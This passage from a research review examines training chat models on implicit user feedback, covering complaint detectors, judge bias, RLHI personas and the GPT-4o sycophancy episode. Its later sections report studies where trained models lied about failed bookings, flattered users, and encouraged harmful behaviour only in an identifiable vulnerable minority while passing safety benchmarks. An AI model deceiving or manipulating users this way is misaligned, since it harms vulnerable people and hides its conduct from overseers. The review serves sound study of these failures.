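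Many refinements are not criticisms of the answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Under their scheme, this counts as an error pointed out with a correction, but the first recipe may have been a good answer to the original request. A model trained to avoid such refinements might start giving vegan recipes to users who didn't ask for them.

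To find out how common this is, they used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each piece of negative feedback held a lesson for everyone who asks the same question. It classified 47.9% as holding one. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these classifications and marked 86.1% as correct. So only about half of the complaints that a detector finds seem suitable for training a general model.

The other half of the rule, that a follow-up question means success, is also unreliable. Some questions express doubt, such as "Are you sure?", and others request something the answer should have contained. Peng's second set of instructions for the labelling model included a warning that users "often ask follow-up questions even when they are dissatisfied". A detector can also wrongly treat a question as negative feedback. After a chatbot had explained in general terms how it worked, a user asked "Can I make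 you on my own computer?" Don-Yehiya's Mixtral detector marked this as a request for clarification, and therefore as negative, but the human annotator considered it a new request.

New requests don't fit the rule, although they made up more than half of the follow-up messages in Jin's count. Grouping them with follow-up questions would turn most of the log into evidence of success. In one of Jin's examples, a user types "hi", the model offers its help, and the user asks for a long poem about AI. The rule would then reward the model for its reply to the greeting. A user who gives up on a bad answer and moves on to another task would also count as satisfied.

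Under a more careful rule, a follow-up would count against the answer only if the user's original request already included what they now want. "I asked for Python, not C++" would count, but the vegan pasta example wouldn't. However, this rule would excuse every answer that lacks something any competent person would have included without being asked, which arguably includes axis labels on a plot. A detector can't decide such cases without a standard for what makes an answer good.

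### Which answer, and whose fault

When a detector correctly marks a message as a complaint, the developer still has to decide which answer it refers to. Don-Yehiya's and Liu's teams both attribute it to the latest answer, and Liu's team lists this choice as a limitation.

Complaints tend to come in runs. Shaikh and colleagues found that a user's first turn in WildChat had a 12% chance of addressing a misunderstanding. After one such turn, the chance that the next would also do so was 30%. In Bing Chat, the figure rose from 8% to 32%. The researchers describe this as early failures compounding. If they are right, one early misreading can lead to three complaints, and a developer who always attributes a complaint to the latest answer will mark down three answers because of it.

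The figures could also arise because some conversations are more difficult than others. Suppose 40% of conversations are difficult, each message in them has a 30% chance of being a complaint regardless of what came before, and nobody complains in the other 60%. The chance of a complaint at the start is then 12%, and the chance of another after the first is 30%, as in WildChat. In this invented case, no fault carries over, so it would be reasonable to blame the latest answer. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to read the runs of complaints and check whether users are still talking about the same fault.

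A vague request can lead to corrections regardless of how the model answers. "Write me a resume", with no details, will lead to several rounds of them. Shaikh's team trained a model to predict, from the user's message without the answer, whether the next message would move the conversation forward, address a misunderstanding or try to clear something up. It scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the request only weakly predicts whether a complaint will follow. The requests it rated most likely to lead to trouble included "I need to remove a heart" and snippets of code with no instructions.

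Liu and colleagues looked for the same effect by scoring prompts on seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, prompts whose answers drew complaints scored 0.231 on average, against 0.311 for random prompts, and they were less specific. In WildChat there was almost no difference (0.317 against 0.314). Vague prompts may explain part of the complaints in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where people were trying out models, but there is no sign of this in WildChat, which is closer to everyday use.

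Praise also follows unusual prompts. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, praised answers came after the weakest prompts (0.181), many of them attempts to get harmful content. In WildChat they came after the best (0.331), and Liu and colleagues suggest that users were praising good answers to concrete, challenging requests. Their breakdown only partly supports this, because prompts with praised answers scored higher than random ones on complexity but lower on specificity and problem solving. The biggest difference was in creativity, where they scored 0.546 and random prompts scored 0.236. A training set of praised WildChat answers would therefore contain a lot of creative writing.

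A vague request doesn't fully excuse the answer, because the model could have asked what the user wanted. Shaikh and colleagues found that the assistants in their logs asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns. So a negative label on the resume may be fair. But if the user later mentions being a nurse, and the developer trains the model to answer "Write me a resume" with a nurse's resume, the model learns to make up details.

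Refusals explain very few complaints. Liu's team grouped the models' answers by similarity to find those that declined a request. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M and less than 1% in WildChat, and they were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. (Complaints about justified refusals can still do harm in training.)

Some users complain about an answer by starting a new conversation. Among people who used WildChat more than once, Shaikh and colleagues found that 10.7% of sessions opened with a correction or rewording of a request from the previous 30 minutes. A system that processes each conversation separately will treat that opening message as a new request. It will also get no training triple from the earlier answer, because the conversation ended there.

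## Whether the feedback improves models

Detectors make many mistakes, and even a correctly detected complaint may reflect only one person's taste. Training on such data could still work if the useful messages outweigh the rest. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues reported that it worked. In 2025, Liu and colleagues found mixed results and some harm. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the feedback is useful and that automatic judges do not detect the improvement.

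### The first training result

For the 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B on answers that users had praised. All three were pretrained models that had learned to continue text but not to hold a conversation. Each fine-tuned model and its original version then answered the same prompts from OpenAssistant, a separate collection of conversations. A human annotator compared 100 pairs of answers per model without knowing which version wrote which answer. The fine-tuned versions won 69%, 81.5% and 77% of the time, from the smallest model to the largest. With GPT-4 as the judge, they won 65%, 74% and 78% of the time.

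A model that has never learned to chat is easy to beat, because almost any sample of chats will teach it to answer questions. Many of the answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M also came from stronger models, whose skill partly carries over to a model that imitates them. The team tested for these effects by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the same number of randomly chosen chats. With GPT-4 as the judge, that model beat the original 75% of the time, against 78% for the model trained on praised answers. With two open reward models as judges, the rates were 64% against 70%, and 68% against 72%.

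Most of the gain therefore came from training on chats, whether or not users had praised them. The remaining three to six points may come from the praise, but the team reported no significance test for that difference and no human evaluation of the random-chat model. The fine-tuned model's win rates rose by another one to four points when the team trained it further with KTO, using complaints as well as praise. The study shows that a pretrained model can learn from this data despite the noise, but not whether the data helps a model that can already chat.

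### Rewriting answers with the complaint in view

Liu and colleagues expected the content of a complaint to be more useful than its polarity. From each log, they took 1,000 exchanges in which their detector had found a complaint, and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each request. They gave it the original answer and the complaint for the feedback-informed answer, and neither for the from-scratch answer. A reward model then scored each answer twice, once with the complaint added to the request and once without it.

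| How often the first answer beat the second | LMSYS-Chat-1M, complaint shown to scorer | LMSYS-Chat-1M, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch over original | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Feedback-informed over original | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Feedback-informed over from-scratch | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |
| Original model's next answer over its first | 58% | 25% | 74% | 29% |

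The low figures with the complaint hidden are partly expected, since a scorer that sees only the request for a pasta recipe has no basis for preferring a vegan one. The feedback-informed answers did better against the originals when the scorer could see the complaint, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-4o-mini had used it. The 48% and 44% are harder to explain, because the scorer had the user's complaint and still did not favour the answers written to address it.

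The two versions differ in more than the use of feedback, though. GPT-4o-mini saw the failed answer when it wrote the feedback-informed version and may have kept too much of it, whereas the from-scratch version was written without that answer. The detector's false alarms could also have made the feedback-informed version worse. If the detector mistook a new request for feedback, the answer would have been rewritten to suit that request instead of the original question.

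The last row of the table shows that in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the answer after a complaint beat the one before it only 58% of the time, even when the scorer could see the complaint. A developer who built DPO pairs by assuming that the second answer was always better would get many of them backwards, at least by this scorer's standard.

### Training on the rewritten answers

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, which is already a chat model, and Mistral-7B on the new answers. They used 20,000 conversations for each setting and averaged the results over five training runs. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which consists of real users' requests. WildBench prompts average 499 tokens, compared with 92 for MT-Bench. GPT-4 graded the answers to both. Higher scores are better, and WildBench scores can be negative.

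| Log | Training data and method | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | KTO on praise and complaints | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| | Random requests, from-scratch answers | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| | Complaint requests, from-scratch answers | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
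| | Complaint requests, feedback-informed answers | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| | Random requests, from-scratch answers | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| | Complaint requests, from-scratch answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| | Complaint requests, feedback-informed answers | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Mistral's large gains come mostly from imitating GPT-4o-mini, so the useful comparison is between training on feedback-informed answers and training on from-scratch answers. With the same requests, feedback-informed answers led to higher MT-Bench scores in three of four cases and made no difference in the fourth, but they led to lower WildBench scores in all four. The largest WildBench gap was 20 points, for Mistral on WildChat, and Vicuna ended up below its starting score with either log. The gap remained when the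 team regraded the Vicuna models trained on WildChat using WildBench's own prompt, with scores of 4.8 for from-scratch answers and 0.1 for feedback-informed ones.

The team also hoped that requests whose answers drew complaints would reveal models' weaknesses and so be better for training than random requests. On MT-Bench, these requests helped Vicuna and hurt Mistral, regardless of which log they came from. The paper's text reports three successes out of four on this benchmark, but its table shows only two. On WildBench, the requests never helped, and only one of the four differences was statistically significant.

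KTO, which uses only the polarity of the feedback, improved Mistral's scores slightly with LMSYS-Chat-1M and much more with WildChat. Vicuna's MT-Bench score barely changed, and its WildBench score fell by two to five points. This fits the 2024 result, where Mistral-7B was also the model that improved. Together, the two studies suggest that polarity labels help a model with little chat training but do little for one already trained on chat. KTO's results can't be compared fairly with those of the other methods, because KTO used the original answers in the logs while the others used answers from GPT-4o-mini.

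Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why the results differ between the benchmarks. The first is that targeted corrections may help with MT-Bench's easier questions but not with harder ones. The second is that the difference may come from how clearly people state their requests. WildBench prompts spell out what the user wants, but a model trained on answers to complaints learns to guess at unspoken wishes, so it may stray from instructions that were already complete. The second explanation fits the vegan recipe well. It could be tested by training only on complaints about things the original request had already specified. If WildBench scores still fell, guessing at unspoken wishes would not be the cause.

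The experiments show that training a model on answers written to address detected complaints doesn't necessarily improve it. They are weaker evidence about the value of the feedback itself, because the same small model detected the complaints and wrote the answers, so its detection mistakes carried over into the training data.

### The reply: judges miss the corrections

In the 2026 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback fixes the particular fault it is about. They first took answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions, mostly on programming, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert a small error into each answer in four different ways. It swapped cause and effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a piece of logic. One example turns "Execute DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'" into a command that deletes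 every user. Gemini also wrote the short message a user might send in reply. People who checked 64 of the altered answers agreed that 92% were wrong.

Two models, the large Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B, then revised the 2,000 damaged answers, once with the simulated user's message and once without it. Both revisions started from the same damaged answer, so only the message differed, which makes this a cleaner comparison than Liu's. The team repeated the procedure with 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs, after a model had removed those that seemed to express personal taste.

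Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, graded the revisions in two ways. One was to check whether each revision addressed the feedback. The other was to compare the two revisions without the feedback and choose the better one or declare a tie.

| | Planted errors, large model | Planted errors, small model | Real complaints, large model | Real complaints, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault fixed without feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% | 70% | 26% |
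| Fault fixed with feedback | 95.6% | 80.8% | 89% | 53% |
| Judge chose the feedback-informed revision | 27.2% | 51.2% | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge chose the other revision | 37.8% | 34.3% | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Judge chose the feedback-informed revision when only it fixed the fault | 54.6% | 80.8% | 34.0% | 54.0% |

Feedback raised the rate of fixes in all four settings, but in three of them the judge more often chose the revision made without feedback. That choice can be reasonable when both revisions fix the fault, since the one made without feedback may be better in other ways. The last row covers pairs where only the revision made with feedback fixed the fault. On real complaints, the judge still chose that revision only 34% or 54% of the time.

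(The paper is inconsistent about the small model on planted errors. Its text gives 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without, where its tables give 80.8% and 49.2%. The averages in the tables agree with the breakdown by type of error, so they are probably the safer figures. The gain is over 30 points either way.)

A user's message can help a model even if it doesn't contain the solution. On a smaller set of planted errors, the team compared messages that explained the fix, messages that only named the problem, and messages that only said the answer was wrong. These raised the small model's fix rate by about 32, 17 and 10 percentage points, respectively, and the large model's by about 9, 6 and 3. Explaining the fix therefore helped roughly three times as much as only saying the answer was wrong. For some errors, only saying the answer was wrong made results worse. When the error was a swapped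 cause and effect, it lowered the large model's success rate from 84.8% to 79.6%.

### Why a judge misses what it could not have fixed

A model has to detect an error both to correct it without help and to choose the corrected answer over the uncorrected one. Without information about which software library a piece of code needs, it will fail at both. When a user supplies that information, the model revising the code succeeds. But both answers look plausible to a judge that has neither the information nor the user's message, and it may choose the one with better formatting, which would make judges least reliable in the cases where feedback helps most.

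Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the small model in which only the revision made with feedback was correct. Gemini judged correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where, as a reviser, it had fixed the error both with and without feedback, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed the feedback. A similar gap appeared when Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions, with about 68% accuracy compared with 81% for the stronger default judge. The link between revising and judging is moderate, because 72% is still well above chance. Some questions may also be harder for any model, whether it is revising or judging.

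An inability to recognise the errors can't explain all of the default judge's mistakes. When shown o3's original answer next to the damaged copy, the judge chose the original between 96.6% and 99.4% of the time, depending on the type of error. It failed on about 1.5% of these pairs overall. Even if all of those failures fell among the 205 cases in which only the large model's feedback-informed revision was right, they would account for at most half of the judge's 93 mistakes there. In the other cases, the judge could recognise the error when nothing else differed, but missed it when the two revisions also differed in wording, structure and length.

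In another experiment with a similar result, the team revised the still-faulty answers a second time, either with or without the feedback. The judge preferred the answers revised twice without feedback by 57.3% to 28.9%. In 123 cases, only the version with feedback had addressed the fault, and the judge chose it in 34.2% of them. The team also classified the changes and found that feedback shifted them from style towards facts, completeness and logic. A judge that rewards polish will therefore tend to rate such revisions lower.

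This matters for training as well as research papers. If the automatic quality filter Jin and colleagues applied to their revisions has the same weakness, it throws out some corrections that only a user could have supplied.

### How far the reply holds

The evidence from planted errors is strong on its main point because the team knew what was wrong with each answer. Human annotators also mostly agreed with the automatic check on whether a revision had fixed the error (a kappa of 0.81). On real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, based on 63 cases. The check also judges revisions against the complaint, so if a user wrongly insists that a correct answer is mistaken, a revision that gives in counts as a success. The researchers accept that the measure is "an approximation only" for real conversations.

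Their other figures add to the doubt. Across all real complaints, the judge chose the large model's feedback-informed revision 32.5% of the time. The rate was 34.0% in the subset where that revision was supposedly the only one to fix the fault. For planted errors, restricting the comparison to the same kind of subset doubled the rate, from 27.2% to 54.6%. Either the judge could barely detect real faults, or many of the real cases were put in the wrong group. The kappa of 0.24 makes the second explanation a serious possibility, so the 34.0% shouldn't be read as the judge's accuracy.

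Nobody checked the judge's side-by-side choices by hand, because the annotators found the task too hard with such long answers and varied topics. They also couldn't rule out that a revision had introduced new mistakes, so the judge may sometimes have had good reasons to prefer the revision made without feedback.

The reply also explains only part of Liu's results. It accounts well for the 19% and 9%, where the scorer was not given the complaint. The 48% and 44% come from a scorer that was given it, and the 2026 study has no side-by-side comparison of that kind. Judge bias does not obviously explain the training results, because GPT-4 graded both benchmarks with the same instructions and mostly gave the feedback-informed models higher marks on MT-Bench. The bias could explain the drop on WildBench only if it were much stronger for long requests, which is possible but untested.

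Most importantly, the 2026 study didn't train any models. Its models had the feedback in their context when they revised an answer. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that such an improvement disappears once the feedback is removed, and that a single message may call for different changes under different conditions, or for no lasting change. A model that can fix a recipe after a complaint still has to learn which future recipes the complaint applies to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but Liu's WildBench scores show how training can go wrong. The reply establishes only that an accurate message from a user helps a model fix faults it would otherwise miss, and that a comparison by an automatic judge can hide this.

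### A game with a checkable goal

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, trained a model on implicit feedback from a game. A person and a model look at the same ten tangrams, abstract shapes that one person might call a bat and another a lowercase w. Only the person knows which three to five are the targets, but only the model can select or deselect shapes, so the person describes the targets in writing. The game succeeds if the model selects all the targets and nothing else within 20 turns, which a program can check without a judge.

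The model was IDEFICS2-8B, which handles both images and text. The researchers first trained it on 25 games between humans, then had it play about 330 games per round with paid online workers. After each round, the original version of IDEFICS2-8B labelled each move in the transcripts as positive or negative based on what the worker wrote next, without access to the targets or the result of the game. In the most successful variant, the researchers then retrained the playing model on the moves labelled positive and deployed it again. They call the method ReSpect.

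Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%, and the average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. Pairs of humans won all their games. To check whether players had simply learned how to talk to the model, the researchers also redeployed the original version in the last round, and it won 33% of its games.

This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn from implicit feedback, because the model learned from its own moves and the players' reactions determined which ones it repeated. In the 2024 study and in Liu's fine-tuning experiments, much of the improvement came from imitating stronger models.

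The game also suits the method far better than ordinary chat does. Players can see at once whether a move is wrong, they want to win, and the right answer doesn't depend on taste. The labelling instructions treated moving on to the next shape as approval. That rule is unreliable in a chat log, but it is more reliable in the game because a player who leaves a wrong shape selected will lose. Precision for the positive labels stayed above 90% if neutral reactions count as correct, so few of the moves labelled positive had drawn a complaint.

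The researchers compared six versions of the method over the first three rounds. Those that learned only from positive moves did best, and adding negative moves made the results worse. The versions trained with KTO came last, and one of them began producing meaningless commands such as "Deselect select". Chen and colleagues reason that a penalty discourages one action without indicating a better one. With ten shapes, ruling out one selection leaves 1,023 other possibilities.

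Chat logs have the opposite balance, but complaints in them often include the correction. ReSpect keeps only the polarity of the feedback, and Chen and colleagues suggest that future work could recover a fuller explanation from the player's words. They also expect that their model improved only at this game and probably lost some other abilities.

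## Sincere feedback that misleads

Players of the tangram game all wanted the same result, but chat users can make the same request and want different things. They also sometimes thank a model for an answer that harms them. In both cases the feedback is misleading but honest, so looking for careless or dishonest users won't detect it.

### One user's taste and the general standard

The user who wanted the pasta recipe to be vegan has a genuine preference, but a general model shouldn't learn it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to filter out such complaints, and 47.9% of real complaints passed the filter as applicable to all users. The filter kept complaints about factual errors, logical flaws, safety problems and crucial omissions, and removed purely subjective remarks ("I don't like your tone") and anything specific to the user's own situation.

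The human reviewer upheld 86.1% of the 165 verdicts, called 7.3% wrong, and lacked the expertise to judge the other 6.7%, so the reviewer agreed with the filter in about 92% of the cases they could judge. This may overstate the filter's accuracy, because the reviewer saw the model's verdict and reasoning alongside each complaint. The paper doesn't report how many of the 12 mistakes let a personal taste through, the kind of mistake that would harm a general model. The filter also covered only complaints, though praise can express taste too. The team did not train a model on the complaints that passed, so the study doesn't show how much the filter helps in training.

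A bigger weakness is that the filter's instructions treat a subjective wish as if it were an unusual one. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise how individual WildChat users like to be answered, and counted the preferences of 5,000 of them:

| Preference | Share of users | Opposite preference | Share of users | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level | 59.8% | Easy for beginners | 24.1% | 16.1% |
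| Expansive | 49.9% | Concise | 36.0% | 14.1% |
| Serious | 84.5% | Casual | 4.9% | 10.6% |
| Structured | 77.1% | Free-form | 9.1% | 13.8% |

By these figures, a general model that learned from "make it shorter" would please 36% of users and annoy 50%, so the filter is right to drop that complaint. A request for clearer structure is just as subjective, but it would please 77% and annoy 9%. The filter would probably drop it as well, and the general model would lose a good default. Counting how many people share a wish would be a better test than asking whether the wish is subjective, though a log rarely contains enough people with the same question to count. (Counting has its own danger, since a developer may take users with rare tastes for trolls, people who give careless or false feedback.)

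### Learning what each user wants

Instead of discarding individual tastes, a developer can teach the model whose tastes they are. Jin and colleagues call their version of this Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, or RLHI. A language model reads a user's messages across conversations and lists up to five points about how that user likes the assistant to respond. The team calls this list the user's persona. (Kleine Buening and colleagues personalise by self-distillation instead, with no written persona.)

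RLHI uses the persona in two ways. The first, user-guided rewrites, trains Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on the pairs of original and revised answers described earlier, but adds the persona to the model's input. In the DPO loss, each $\pi(y \mid x)$ becomes $\pi(y \mid x, p_u)$, where $p_u$ is the persona of user u.

If the persona mentions a vegan diet, the model can learn to prefer the vegan recipe for users with that persona without changing what it gives everyone else. But if a user mentions the diet once and the persona's five points leave it out, the preference pair teaches the model to give vegan recipes in general, which is the mistake the method is meant to avoid.

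The second method, user-based rewards, needs no follow-up message. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model that is given the persona scores each one. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the pair, and the team generates new pairs during training.

The team kept only English WildChat conversations of at most ten turns, from users with between 3 and 100 conversations. Three gave enough material for a persona, while more than 100 suggested an automated script. They also removed the Midjourney prompts and used a language model to pick out the users who gave meaningful feedback. The rewrites they trained on came from 1,268 users, well under 1% of the people in the log.

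They then kept only pairs in which the rewrite scored at least as high as the original on the persona-conditioned reward, but no more than 1 higher, because a large gap often means that the request was ambiguous. The original also had to reach a minimum score and a length of at least 1,878 (the paper gives no unit), because unclear requests tend to produce short answers. These rules also remove some of the clearest corrections. The answer "YES, water is wet." is far too short to pass, so the complaint "I said YES or NO only" would never reach training.

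### Where RLHI's gains come from

For the test, the team held out the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 compared the trained models' answers with the original ChatGPT answers. These are the win rates when the models could see the user's persona:

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Fits the persona | Follows instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 29.2% | 31.3% |
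| Rewrites from scratch, without the follow-up | 54.6% | 40.4% | 47.3% |
| Rewards without a persona | 54.2% | 42.8% | 48.4% |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |
| Rewards with a persona | 62.3% | 44.7% | 52.5% |

Training on rewrites that ignored the user's feedback raised the overall win rate by 16 points, and using the feedback added another 7.6. Quality filtering mattered more than either. User-guided rewrites raised the win rate by 23.4 points with filtering but only 2.5 without it.

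Follow-ups hardly helped on two standard benchmarks, which have no user to adapt to. User-guided rewrites scored 35.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 51.2 on Arena-Hard, against 34.7% and 50.0 for rewrites from scratch. This may be because much of what the model learned from follow-ups was individual taste, although Jin and colleagues point out that the benchmarks also use harder, single-turn prompts.

The test of personalisation is circular. The judge wrote each user's persona from the same earlier conversations, and with the same prompt, as the models did. A high score therefore shows that an answer matches a language model's description of the user, which may be wrong. In a human check, ten people judged 50 turns each and preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They judged on behalf of users they had never met, and they didn't compare RLHI with the versions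 that ignored the feedback.

In a separate experiment on mathematics, simulated users pointed out the first wrong step in 10,000 faulty solutions, without correcting it. Training on solutions rewritten after this feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Jin and colleagues reasonably left out personas, since a wrong step is wrong for everyone. They report no comparison with rewrites made without the feedback, so the gain may not come from it.

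Personas carry a risk that the win rates don't measure. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages from invented users who made false or doubtful claims. The models wrongly agreed 6.97 percentage points more often when a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect came from the match between user and profile, not from the extra text. RLHI also puts the persona right before the request. The effect may be smaller there because RLHI's personas describe how a user likes to be answered, not who the user is. But one of the five points in a persona could easily be "prefers supportive replies", which might also encourage the model to agree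 wrongly.

### When users approve of what harms them

A model that adapts to each user's approval can also learn whose approval is easy to win. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They then trained the model with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ratings and repeated the cycle.

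They chose four situations in which they expected trouble. In one, a user asked for a booking, but the tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users gave honest reports of the error bad ratings, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and rated it well for encouraging them. Within a few rounds of training, the model began to do so.

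Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so the team reran the therapy experiment with a population in which only 2% of users did. The background text suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the text did not describe the 2% as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

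A model that can identify the vulnerable 2% can learn to give them harmful encouragement, even though the other 98% rate it badly. Suppose, as an invented example, that the vulnerable users rate harmful encouragement +1 and honest advice −1, and everyone else does the reverse. If the model can't tell the groups apart, encouragement gets an average reward of 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and training removes it. If it can tell them apart, honest advice for everyone gets 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, but encouraging only the vulnerable users gets 1.00. The minority's size affects how quickly the model finds this strategy, but the strategy gets the highest reward at any size. The formula for the best policy under RLHF, given earlier, has the same property, because it balances reward against the penalty separately for each prompt.

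The developer sees average approval rise from 0.96 to 1.00, which looks like a small improvement. If the model encourages 90% of the vulnerable users, it does so in 1.8% of therapy conversations. If therapy makes up one conversation in fifty, that is about one in 2,800 conversations overall. A random check of a few hundred would probably miss it. A benchmark whose prompts contain no sign of a vulnerable user would probably miss it too, since it measures only how the model treats the majority. In the experiment where 2% of users were vulnerable, the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users and agree with them) and toxicity were no worse than before training.

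Two countermeasures failed to solve the problem. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The team also used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and in the booking task it stopped the lies. But the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which was harder for GPT-4o mini to recognise as harmful.

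Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour, so we can't infer from the experiment how often this happens in practice. It does show that the incentive exists even when only a few users reward bad behaviour, as long as the model has some clue to who they are. A persona or a memory of past conversations can provide that clue, so the team compares personalisation that goes wrong to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a particular cue.

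### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Real users' approval has misled a developer at least once. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April the company had decided something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

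OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also made several other changes, including to memory. OpenAI believes that all these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the ratings from the other changes, so the episode is only suggestive evidence that the ratings were the cause.

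OpenAI has explained why it missed the problem. Before the release, it gave the new model to a small number of users, compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one, and found that they liked the new model. But this test relied on much the same kind of approval as the new training signal, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would naturally pass. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because users liked it.

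Training on follow-up messages would have the same weakness as training on explicit feedback such as thumbs ratings if the developer kept only whether each message was positive or negative. "Finally someone who agrees with me" would then count as ordinary praise. Complaints can also mislead. A user who is told that a plan is reckless may reply "you're being negative, try again", and an answer rewritten to satisfy that complaint will be more agreeable and less accurate.

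### Proxies for satisfaction

Some developers measure what users do instead of asking what they think. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used conversations between the public and BlenderBot, an earlier chatbot. They treated a reply as good if, for instance, the user then wrote at length, responded warmly or kept talking. Human evaluators found that the resulting models improved on the original, but training for longer conversations could make the chatbot more controversial or unfriendly. Training for positive sentiment or reactions could make it less so.

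That is plausible, since people stay to argue. But it doesn't make sentiment a safe choice. BlenderBot was built for small talk, where a pleasant reaction is almost the entire goal. An assistant that gives advice can earn warm reactions the same way GPT-4o did. Length and warmth each measure part of what people value, and each can mislead in a different way.

### How much sycophancy comes from users

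People seem to like sycophantic answers, even ones that are bad for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 1,604 people took part in two experiments, including one in which they discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, although it made them less inclined to act considerately towards others.

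The preference for agreeable answers is weaker in data that developers train on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined 12,759 votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two models. Visitors chose the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. Much of the difference was harmless, because the user had made a valid claim and the agreeable answer was right.

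For invalid moral claims, however, such as a user's defence of treating a friend badly, the gap in real users' votes rose from 8.6 points to 23.4 in favour of the more agreeable answer. These are the cases where agreement is most likely to harm someone. Among paid workers asked to imagine themselves as the user, the gap was 3.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to study people's values in five countries, it was −2.3, a slight preference for the less agreeable answer. The groups differed in who took part and what they saw, so the instructions may not explain the contrast. The two answers in Chatbot Arena also usually came from different models, which may have differed in more than agreeableness.

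In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) doubt that preferences are the main cause of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and made no difference or lowered the score in the other five.

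This is good evidence against the idea that models start out neutral and learn flattery from human votes. It is weaker evidence about what happened at OpenAI, which added live users' ratings to the training of a finished product. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a model on such ratings or on follow-up messages. A developer who trains on them is probably strengthening a tendency the model already has, but we still don't know by how much.

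### Is it paternalistic to override approval?

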